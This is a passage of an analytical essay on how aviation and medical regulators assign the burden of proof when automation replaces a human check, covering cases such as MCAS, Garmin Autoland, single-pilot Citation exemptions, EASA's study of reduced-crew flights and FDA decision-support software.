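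In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that a learned model's behaviour is inseparable from its data and training, and may change when the operating context or data quality changes. EASA therefore wants evidence about how engineers selected and labelled the data, whether the data represent real operations, and how well the model copes with unfamiliar cases. It also wants operators to monitor performance after launch. Such evidence can support a measurable error rate, but it still cannot show a rate as low as one in a billion. Showing that a system misreads fewer than one image in 100,000, for example, would require it to read about 300,000 independent images in a row without error.

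EASA divides AI in aviation into levels. At Level 1, the system helps a person obtain information or decide. At Level 2, it can make decisions and act under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention. (There is also a Level 0, for tools that process information without contributing to decisions.)

EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. They also bring the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into aviation law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

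Level 3 is further from becoming law. In June 2026 EASA released a draft concept paper that covers it for the first time, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. Concept papers are guidance, and this draft was still open for comment. Manufacturers can meanwhile seek approval project by project. By 2023 EASA was applying its earlier concept papers through special conditions, which are extra rules that a regulator writes for a design with unusual features. The applicant still bears the burden of proof, but the applicant and EASA have to work out much of what would meet it.

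A human check can still reduce that burden. EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This gives applicants a reason to overstate how much checking will happen. The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar incentive. EASA seems aware of the risk, since it notes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic.

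### Autopilots, and landing in fog

The US rule for autopilots, section 25.1329, relies more explicitly on a human. It requires a quick way for each pilot to disconnect the autopilot, a distinct warning when it disconnects, and a clear display of what the autopilot is doing. An autopilot must not put hazardous loads on the aircraft or take it dangerously off its path, even when the autopilot malfunctions. This requirement assumes that the pilot starts to correct the problem within a reasonable time. In flight tests, the test pilot typically waits about three seconds after noticing a fault in cruise, or one second on approach, before taking over.

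A pilot can't be relied on to take over from a failed autopilot and land in thick fog, when the runway isn't visible. In Category III conditions, the lowest-visibility class, the crew may not see the runway until the aircraft is less than 100 feet up, if they see it at all before touchdown. Manufacturers can handle this with a fail-passive or a fail-operational system. A fail-passive system leaves the aircraft stable and in trim after a failure, and the pilot then lands by sight or climbs away. A fail-operational system has enough duplication to complete the landing after any one failure, even if the pilot can't see the runway.

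The system also has to land accurately when nothing breaks. Under the US and European criteria, the aircraft may touch down within about 60 metres of the start of the runway in no more than one landing in a million on average, and more than about 820 metres past it in no more than one in a million. The same limit applies to landings in which an outer wheel comes down more than about 21 metres from the centreline.

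Manufacturers can't fly three million test landings, but they can simulate that many. They vary the simulated wind, turbulence, aircraft weight and errors in the radio beam that guides the aircraft, then check the simulator against a much smaller number of real landings. This works better than testing software for unknown bugs because engineers know quite well how wind and weight vary. The simulator still can't reveal a problem that its designers didn't think to include.

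Regulators once explicitly judged automatic landing against human pilots. When British regulators developed their criteria in the 1960s, they aimed for no more than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings, about ten times better than pilots' record at the time.

### The pilots in the 737 MAX assessment

A manufacturer can also meet its burden of proof by assuming a pilot will deal with a failure. Boeing did this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software it added to the 737 MAX to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

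Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing based this classification on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the problem, pull back on the controls, and trim the aircraft to relieve the force. It also assumed that, if necessary, they would follow an existing memorised procedure and switch off the motor that moved the stabiliser.

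The rules allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and they allow a single fault to cause it. If Boeing had assumed that pilots might not respond in time, the failure would have been classified as catastrophic, and the system would have needed a second sensor.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but the NTSB found that the simulator moved the stabiliser as MCAS would without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause this. A faulty sensor would also make the control column shake to warn of a stall, and trigger warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. An airline crew would therefore have to diagnose several problems at once, instead of the single one the test pilots faced.

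Earlier evidence also suggested that pilots might respond too slowly. The guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and considered the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual, pushed the nose down. The captain used the trim switches to bring it back up, and MCAS started again five seconds later. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, this happened more than 20 times before the captain handed over control. The first officer's corrections were too short, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

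The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, eventually switched off the stabiliser motor and reached their destination. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also switched off the motor, but they couldn't turn the stabiliser back by hand at high speed. They apparently restored power, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, differed from what Boeing had assumed in its assessment.

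MCAS met its requirements, so more careful programming would not have prevented the accidents. Boeing's method was also not unusual. The Indonesian investigators found that its assumptions about pilots, which turned out to be wrong, were consistent with industry guidelines.

The method has changed only partly. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly. The FAA now asks manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise the warnings and are likely to act in time, and to consider what happens if they don't. It also warns against relying on the crew in place of good system design. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the manufacturer can treat the crew's correct response as certain, whereas a mechanical part such as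 a valve needs a failure rate in the fault tree.

### Landing when the pilot can't fly

The US rule for systems on small aircraft, *14 C.F.R. § 23.2510*, also requires more severe failures to be less likely. These aircraft often have one pilot and no backup if that pilot falls ill. In May 2020 the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland, the first system that can take over in such an emergency and land without human help.

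Anyone on board can start Emergency Autoland by pressing a guarded button. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, it can also start by itself if the pilot doesn't respond after it detects erratic flying or after an automatic emergency descent begins. The system then chooses a suitable airport using terrain, obstacle and weather data, flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026). On the way, it broadcasts messages to air traffic controllers and briefs the passengers on the cockpit screens.

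Without this system, the aircraft would usually be in much more danger than with a competent pilot flying. The UK CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, describes the system as an attempt to save an aircraft that might otherwise be lost. The Air Current traces the idea to a 1999 accident in which a Learjet's crew lost consciousness after the cabin lost pressure. The aircraft flew on for nearly four hours before crashing in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. Even a fairly unreliable landing system would be an improvement on that. The risk that the system takes over from a pilot who is able to fly needs more scrutiny.

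The first real emergency use of Garmin's Autoland, on 20 December 2025, involved two pilots who could still fly the aircraft. Their Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and the system engaged automatically. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. After some initial confusion, they decided to monitor the system rather than disconnect it, according to FLYING Magazine's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*. AIN reports that they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and that the aircraft landed safely near Denver. The system's standard radio message announces "pilot incapacitation", which would have misled anyone listening.

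Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reported in October that this was still the only recorded real-world activation. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. Showing a rate of at least 99% would take about 300 landings without a failure. The King Air's pilots could also have stepped in, so the landing did not show how the system performs when nobody on board can fly. Evidence for that case still comes from the tests and analysis that Garmin and the aircraft makers had to provide before anyone relied on the system.

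## Flying with fewer pilots and the test of equivalent safety

Regulators can hold an autopilot to a fixed failure rate, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but they have no such figure for a co-pilot. When someone wants to fly with a smaller crew, regulators usually ask instead for an equivalent level of safety, which means the new arrangement must be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

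The test doesn't require applicants to measure how safe flying is in absolute terms, but unlike a non-inferiority trial, it has no stated margin. No amount of data can prove that a smaller crew isn't even slightly less safe, so officials have to judge how large a possible difference to accept. They also have to choose the baseline, which could be two alert pilots or two pilots on an ordinary night flight, when one may be dozing.

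The evidence about smaller crews has mostly been inconclusive, so decisions have depended heavily on who bore the burden of proof. Faced with such evidence, American officials accepted the smaller crew in 1981 and 1984, but European and American regulators kept the larger one in 2025 and 2026.

### The flight engineer

Many older airliners carried a flight engineer, who managed the fuel, electrical and other systems from a panel behind the two pilots. Jets without one had flown in the US since the mid-1960s, and by 1980 they made 42% of scheduled airline passenger departures. But when the FAA approved the new McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80 jet for a crew of two in August 1980, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, the government averted a pilots' walkout on 2 March 1981 through an agreement that led to a presidential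 task force.

The three members had 120 days, in which they held ten days of hearings, flew as observers in dozens of cockpits and commissioned their own analysis of the accident record. In July, *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) unanimously found that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". The members expected the same of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development.

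The burden of proof formally lay with the manufacturer, which had to show under the certification rules that its proposed crew was sufficient for safe operation, given each person's workload. This standard differs slightly from equivalent safety, because two people might be sufficient even if three would be safer. Most advocates of a third crew member accepted that two-person crews were safe and argued that a third person provided an extra margin of safety.

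They thought pilots needed that margin when the workload peaked, when automated systems failed, or when one pilot fell ill. They also wanted a third person to look for other aircraft. ALPA conceded that the third crew member might one day become unnecessary, but it thought the FAA's tests had not shown that this was already the case. The unions complained that the FAA had ignored mental workload, had not used ordinary airline pilots or worst-case scenarios in its flight tests, and had never compared crews of two and three in a full simulation of a flight.

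The Task Force examined 230 accidents involving US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. It classified 74 as crew-related, meaning that investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Crew of two | Crew of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
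| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The Task Force found only the difference in the top row statistically significant. Most of that difference came from Boeing 747s, whose accidents were mainly turbulence injuries. Having a flight engineer aboard doesn't cause turbulence, so the difference is poor evidence that smaller crews are safer.

The crew-related accident rates are more relevant, but they are lower for two-person crews when counted by departure and lower for three-person crews when counted by hour. The published rates imply that flights averaged about 55 minutes with two-person crews and about 1 hour 50 minutes with three-person crews. Most accidents happen near airports, so counting by the hour makes short flights look worse, which gave the Task Force a good reason to prefer departures.

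Even by departure, though, the data could not settle the matter. The rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three. The smaller crews' rate was 0.84 times the larger crews' rate. If accidents occur independently, the standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is

√(1/23 + 1/51) ≈ 0.25

This gives a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.4, so the smaller crews might have had anywhere from half as many crew-related accidents per departure to 40% more. Per hour, their rate was 1.6 times as high, with an interval from about 1.0 to 2.7.

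McLucas and colleagues described the two safety records as "statistically indistinguishable" and inferred that crews of two were "at least as safe". The inference doesn't follow, because a 30% increase could easily have gone undetected in these data.

The unions' evidence was suggestive but had its own problems. In a 1969 study by United Air Lines and ALPA, the third crew member on a Boeing 737 spotted significantly more traffic and significantly more missed procedures than either pilot. Two-person crews filed significantly more voluntary reports of straying from their assigned altitude, but the Task Force often had to infer crew size from the account in the report, and some crews may have been more willing to report. In near-collisions that three-person crews noticed in time to act, the third member saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. That is close to the share expected if all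 three looked equally well, and it doesn't show how often the pilots would have missed the aircraft without the third member.

The Task Force was also sceptical of Boeing's claim that two-person crews had a better record. An FAA study had found a significantly lower accident rate for these crews, but the advantage disappeared when the Task Force applied the FAA's own criteria consistently and removed 50 more accidents.

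The decision therefore rested heavily on the certification tests, which the Task Force thought clearly showed that two people could handle the DC-9-80. Once it accepted those tests, the unions in effect had to show that a third person would make flying safer, and inconclusive accident data counted against them.

The Task Force accepted some of the unions' criticism for future certifications. It recommended adding airline pilots to certification teams, improving workload assessments, testing combinations of failed equipment, and studying crews in full-flight simulations. This raised the standard of proof for the next manufacturer without shifting the burden of proof. The DC-9-80 kept its certificate because its tests had matched the state of the art.

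ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* now describes the two-person crew as "rigorously tested and proven to be safe", a stronger claim than the accident data supported in 1981. The union once opposed two-person crews but has since become their main American defender.

### The Cessna Citation exemptions

The FAA certifies large aircraft under Part 25 of the US aviation regulations and small ones under Part 23. Some early Cessna Citation business jets have versions certified under each part. The Part 23 versions can fly with one pilot if they carry certain additional equipment, but the Part 25 versions need two. In 1984 the FAA gave Cessna an exemption that let a single pilot fly the Part 25 versions under certain conditions.

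Commenters on the proposal worried about safety. The FAA replied at the time that no data specifically showed one pilot in a Part 23 Citation to be less safe than two in a Part 25 Citation, according to its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026). The agency also expected the exemption to save operators money, give them more flexibility, and produce data that could help it decide whether to change the general rule.

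This reply put the burden of proof on the critics, but it is the person seeking an exemption who has to explain how it will provide an equivalent level of safety, or at least not reduce safety. A lack of data showing harm could mean that there was no harm or that nobody had collected the right data. The similar Part 23 jets provided some evidence that one person could manage the work, but this was weaker than a comparison of one and two pilots in the same jet.

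According to the FAA, the exemptions relied on training, checks and operating conditions. No new automation took over the second pilot's work. Most operating conditions work only if people follow them, and the FAA eventually made compliance harder to ensure by giving exemptions to training companies as well. A company could train a pilot, test them and sign their logbook, and the pilot could then fly alone. The company had no continuing role, and if it lost its exemption, the pilot might not find out.

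In 2024 the FAA learned that some companies were offering training under exemptions that belonged to others. It began a wider review and found incomplete records, required flight training done in a ground-based training device instead of an aircraft, and improper checks by examiners, some of whom had falsified records. It reviewed 14 exemption holders that operated under Part 61, one of three sets of training rules involved, and withdrew or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 because they had broken the conditions or had not answered its requests for information.

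This is strong evidence that the substitute for a second pilot often existed only on paper. It doesn't measure how safe single-pilot flying is when the training is done properly. The FAA offered accident data on safety, but many people have misunderstood what the data compare.

### What "twice the rate" compares

According to the AI-generated summary attached to Godlewski's *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (2026), single-pilot Citations have twice the accident rate of two-pilot operations. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford made a similar comparison in October.

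But the FAA notice compares two groups of Citations, both flown by a single pilot. Over 18 years, the Part 25 Citations had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as the Part 23 Citations. Since both groups have the same number of pilots, the difference between them is the aircraft and the people who fly them.

The exemption changed the number of pilots in a Part 25 Citation, so the most useful comparison would be between one and two pilots in those jets. The FAA instead compared one pilot in the Part 23 jets with two in the Part 25 jets in 1984, and one pilot in each in 2026. A twofold difference in accident rates in the 2026 comparison would show that removing the second pilot doubled the rate only if the two groups compared in 1984 were equally safe and stayed so. But in 1984 the FAA simply had no data showing a difference, and it has published nothing to suggest that the groups were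 equal then or stayed equal for 40 years.

Other differences could explain at least part of the doubling. The Part 23 group includes the Citation Mustang and CitationJet families, which are generally newer designs made for one pilot. The Part 23 versions of the early Citations are the most closely related to the exempted jets, but the FAA combined all the Part 23 models in one figure. The exempted jets may also attract different owners, or fly to different airports in different weather.

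The FAA also divided accidents by the number of aircraft, without accounting for how much each one flew. Suppose 100 jets in one group fly 300 hours a year each and have six accidents, while 100 in the other fly 150 hours each and have three. The first group has twice as many accidents per aircraft but the same number per hour. If the older jets fly less, which is quite plausible, the per-aircraft comparison instead understates the gap, and the true gap per hour is more than twofold. In 1984 the FAA had expected the exemption to produce useful data, but if it ever collected flight hours by crew size, it did not use them here.

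Without the number of accidents, outsiders also can't tell how much of the gap might be due to chance. If one group had 20 accidents and an equally large group had 10, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.9 to 4.3. With 100 and 50 accidents, it would narrow to about 1.4 to 2.8. The FAA said it had made conservative assumptions about how many pilots were on board, presumably because accident records don't always make this clear, but it did not explain the assumptions in the notice.

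The notice also mentions two crashes. In May 2025 a Citation crashed near San Diego, killing all six people on board and injuring eight on the ground. The FAA found that the pilot had received an improper proficiency check six months earlier. In December 2025 a Citation II crashed at Statesville, North Carolina, killing seven people, including the retired racing driver Greg Biffle. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that one airline-qualified pilot was on board with his son, who had a private licence but was not qualified as the required second-in-command. Investigators had not determined the cause of either crash when the FAA published its notice, so neither yet shows that a second pilot would have helped.

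Ryan also quotes the FAA's finding that the exemptions "do not provide an equivalent level of safety". The evidence supports only the weaker claim that nobody has shown they do. That is enough to decide against an exemption, because the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to depart from the two-pilot rule. The audit also justified action without any accident statistics, because many training companies were not meeting the conditions under which the FAA had allowed single-pilot flights.

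### The pilots ask for the data

The FAA's decision took effect within days of its announcement on 25 September 2026. *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) and the owners' group Citation Jet Pilots asked for a delay of at least 90 days and a joint working group. They argued that the FAA had not released the accident data others would need to check its analysis, and had not distinguished between operators who followed the rules and those who broke them. Citation Jet Pilots also filed freedom of information requests for the data.

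The groups were in effect asking the FAA to justify requiring a second pilot, at least for operators with a clean record. After 40 years of legal single-pilot flying, they understandably regarded the exemption as the status quo. But the aircraft's certification had always required two pilots, and by that standard the owners were still asking for a departure from the rule.

Their demand for the data is reasonable on either view. If operators have to show equivalent safety, they need to know which accidents the FAA counted and how it decided who was flying alone. Releasing the data wouldn't shift the burden of proof or require the FAA to restore the exemptions in the meantime.

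Responding at an NBAA conference in October, Bedford agreed to keep talking and conceded that "maybe we could have done better working with industry", but he defended the decision as the product of years of data. He said the FAA shouldn't consider an exemption that can't reach "at least an equivalent level of safety" (Ryan, 2026, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*). As of 22 October the FAA had not changed its policy or given a timetable for restoring single-pilot flights.

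The NBAA suggested combining extra training with a supplemental type certificate, an approval for modifying an existing type of aircraft. AIN reports that some other countries have used this process and that Bedford thought it offered "a little more clarity". The certificate would have a practical advantage over a logbook signature because an inspector can check whether a jet has the approved equipment. The applicant would have to persuade the FAA before anyone flew the modified jet alone.

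### One pilot awake during the cruise

Airlines and manufacturers have a larger change in mind for long flights, called "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. The EU currently requires two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner, and long flights often carry extra pilots so that crew members can take turns sleeping. Under the change, airlines would need fewer pilots on board. EASA started a rulemaking task to make this possible, on condition that it was at least as safe as flying with today's crews.

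EASA then commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

The researchers first described how two pilots handle scenarios such as a fuel leak, a fire, a sick passenger or a change of altitude, then worked out what would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry and a large survey of pilots. They also ran two sets of simulator experiments, one in an A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and waking up, and one in an A350 simulator to study normal flying and equipment failures. The lone-pilot periods lasted up to 150 minutes, including the time for the second pilot to wake up and return. Pilots can already take short naps in the cockpit, which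 EU guidance limits to 45 minutes.

In the A320 experiment, crews reported high fatigue during the lone-pilot period in 80% of cases, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They found their workload comfortable and were bored throughout. Automating more of the work might therefore make it harder for the remaining pilot to stay awake.

A lone pilot who becomes incapacitated also has nobody in the next seat to notice. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, averaging about 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues argue that an automatic monitor should perform similarly, but they found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Cameras can measure drooping eyelids, but sunglasses or changing light might interfere. A system that monitors for strange control inputs has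 little data during a cruise in which the pilot isn't expected to touch the controls.

How often this matters depends heavily on what counts as incapacitation. A companion study by Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, gives a rate of up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours. The pilot survey, in which 4,161 people answered questions on this subject, suggests that pilots notice subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 hours, or about 44,000 times as often. The survey did not define "subtle", and the researchers assume that many answers refer to severe tiredness. If the survey rate were right, about one 150-minute period in 200 would include such an episode.

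The same study describes American accident data from 1980 to 1989. In all 51 cases of incapacitation on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft. The 32 cases on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Charter aircraft differ from airliners in many ways, but this comparison needs less statistical care than the one between Citations because a second pilot obviously helps when the first collapses.

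The second pilot is on board during the lone-pilot periods but may be of limited use when first woken. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, or grogginess after waking, can impair judgment for up to 35 minutes. Most participants in the failure experiments had trouble sticking to a fixed recovery period, and some thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to stand by during an emergency. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

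The A320 crews dealt with an engine fire equally well after an interrupted lone-pilot period and after a normal one. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment did not test a lone pilot facing a fire while a colleague sleeps. The second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, though for less than three minutes. The researchers also warn that few people took part. If 20 crews all handle an emergency correctly, for example, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

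Cross-checking may be harder to replace. In one experiment, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport to divert to. The pilots corrected the mistake after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. A computer could check whether a runway is long enough, but the researchers doubt that current technology can check every decision a pilot might make. The experiment shows what the second pilot contributes, though one mistake in a small experiment doesn't establish how often lone pilots make them. Accident records tend to miss this contribution because a corrected mistake rarely causes an accident.

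The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems meant to support the handover between pilots, so the researchers wrote that the systems' effectiveness "cannot be estimated". The manufacturers also said that their aircraft would monitor pilots for incapacitation, but did not explain how well the monitors worked. They may have had commercial reasons for secrecy, but under a human-required default, secrecy hurts the company that wants the change. It would help that company under an automation-permitted default.

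The study also used a demanding standard, under which new equipment had to match a watchful colleague. Many pilots in the survey reported that they had fallen asleep in the cockpit or seen someone else do so, and a fair comparison would include the times when the second pilot wasn't watching. On long flights with extra crew, though, the airline can replace a tired pilot with a rested one, so an exhausted crew of two is probably not the best comparison for those flights.

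### What would count as evidence

EASA accepted the result, calling it "aligned with expectations". Its conclusion applies to current cockpit designs, so it doesn't rule out a future "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the pilot's alertness and protects against security threats. EASA wants manufacturers to prove such technology in ordinary two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews.

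The manufacturers told the researchers that advanced systems, new procedures and training can together make up for the missing pilot. One suggested that cabin crew could check regularly on the pilot flying. The researchers thought this could help with drowsiness, but someone who checks every 15 minutes might notice a problem much later than a colleague in the next seat would. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

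The promised savings are uncertain too. Rutten and colleagues expected extra costs for equipment and training. They did not expect airlines to benefit financially unless regulators extended pilots' maximum working hours, and they found no sign that regulators planned to do so. A modest benefit weakens the case for accepting any doubt about whether the operation is equally safe, although it doesn't affect the safety itself.

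ALPA had rejected smaller crews before the study. In a white paper on Cleared to Dream, a website for aspiring pilots, it argues that there is "no replacement" for having at least two pilots on the flight deck. It credits teams of at least two pilots with preventing accidents in an estimated 50 million events. The union is right that accident statistics leave out most of these successes. But the total doesn't show how many of the events one pilot could have handled alone, or with better automation.

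ALPA's position also leaves applicants little room to meet the burden of proof, since new evidence can't help them if nothing could ever replace the second pilot. In 1981 the union at least accepted that better technology and a better air traffic system might make the third crew member unnecessary.

EASA's plan could produce some of the missing evidence. With both pilots still in their seats, an airline could record whether a monitor detects drowsiness as quickly as a colleague does, and how often the second pilot catches a mistake that the equipment missed. The airline couldn't learn how a pilot behaves after two hours alone at night, because the other pilot would be there. Manufacturers would still need simulator studies for that, using the systems they intend to sell and many more crews than the 2025 study had.

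## When medical software may replace a clinician's check

Whether medical software advises a clinician or acts without one largely determines what its maker has to prove. In the US, a company whose program only advises clinicians may not have to prove anything to a regulator, because a clinician is supposed to catch the mistakes. Similarly, Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS assumed that pilots would respond, which reduced what Boeing had to prove about the software. If no clinician will check the output of medical software, someone usually has to show how well it works on its own.

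### Four conditions for avoiding regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software meant to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some of the programs that help clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which a program must meet:

1. It doesn't process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
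2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to them.
4. It is intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A program that meets all four conditions is not legally a device, so its maker doesn't have to show the FDA that its advice is good. The maker also first decides whether the program qualifies, and if it gets this wrong, the FDA has to notice the product and challenge it. The fourth condition, like the word "solely" in the GDPR, lets a company avoid the burden of proof by pointing to a human.

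The first condition limits this considerably. Software that looks for tumours in a scan is still regulated as a device even if a radiologist checks every result. The third condition excludes programs that advise patients directly.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA published new guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a revised version on 29 January. The four conditions are set by statute and have not changed, but the FDA now interprets them more permissively than it did in 2022.

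The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, unregulated software could previously offer only a list of treatments. The FDA still says software that gives a specific directive fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules.

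Whether the FDA oversees a medical program depends more on the type of data and the time available than on the consequences of a mistake. A program may now recommend a single antibiotic without FDA oversight if it relies on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA will oversee it as a device. A program may also estimate a patient's risk of a future heart attack without oversight, but not the risk over the next 24 hours. A doctor would have to check both versions of each program, and a wrong antibiotic does the same harm whichever data led to it.

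Replacing a list of options with a single recommendation is easy to defend when only one option is good, since adding bad ones wouldn't help anybody. But the program may be wrong that there is only one good option, and without a list to prompt a comparison, the doctor has to think of the alternatives.

The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias, in which people follow incorrect advice or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. It warns that both errors are more likely when people have to act quickly. According to the National Law Review, the FDA now considers time pressure and the level of automation under the fourth condition. This is more logical, because both affect whether a clinician can review the advice. The change may not matter much in practice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes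 that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions hasn't changed, and that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions count as "time critical".

### The ability to review and actual review

The FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth condition, the software or its labelling describe the intended patients, the data the program needs, how the developers built and tested it, and any important information missing from the patient's record. This makes review possible, but a doctor with 15 minutes for a patient and no particular reason to doubt the recommendation is unlikely to spend five of those minutes reading about a validation study, even though the decision isn't time-critical in the FDA's sense.

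Suppose two programs each recommend the wrong drug for 40 of every 1,000 patients. Doctors catch 30 of the first program's mistakes and four of the second's, so ten patients get the wrong drug with the first program and 36 with the second. Doctors are therefore an effective check on the first program but close to a nominal one on the second. Both programs could still have identical labels and meet the fourth condition, because the statute's test is what the software is *intended* to enable.

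A developer could test whether clinicians catch its program's errors by planting known mistakes among ordinary recommendations and counting how many the clinicians correct before a patient is affected. The FDA says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. Such testing might show only that clinicians understand the program's explanation when asked to read it. Experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that they will read it unprompted.

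Still, there is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Doctors have long used textbooks, guidelines and drug-interaction tables without trials of how carefully they read them. If the FDA demanded a trial for every reminder to order a blood test, hospitals would have fewer useful reminders. The argument is weaker for a program that recommends a specific drug for a specific patient, because its output is closer to a colleague's opinion than to a textbook.

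### An eye test without an eye doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels and can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

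Patients the software clears may not see a specialist that year, so its maker had to show in advance how often the software was right. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the evidence in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Michael Abràmoff had founded the company that made the software, but an independent reading centre in Wisconsin determined which patients had the disease.

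The trial compared the software with the reading centre, which used wider photographs and three-dimensional scans that the software was not given. It had no group of patients examined by ordinary clinicians, and therefore no non-inferiority margin. The targets were to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild retinopathy (sensitivity) and to clear at least 82.5% of those without it (specificity).

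The software detected 173 of 198 patients with the disease, or 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of 621 without it, or 89.5%. Both rates exceeded their targets. But the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 82% to 91%, so the trial didn't establish that the true rate was above 85%. If the FDA had required the whole interval to lie above 85%, the trial would have needed about 750 patients with the disease to pass at the same detection rate.

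This standard of proof was moderate, but the comparator was hard to match. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists doing routine eye examinations found between about a third and three-quarters of the cases that such a reading centre would find. A trial against those ophthalmologists might have been much easier to pass. But an ophthalmologist might also notice glaucoma or a tumour, which IDx-DR doesn't check for, so the trial tested a replacement for only one part of the eye examination.

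A comparison between software and a clinician's check should also count missed checks, because many people with diabetes skip their annual eye examination. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) randomised 164 young people with diabetes either to have an AI eye examination during a visit to their diabetes clinic or to receive a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of those referred, so most of the referral group went without the human check that the software would replace.

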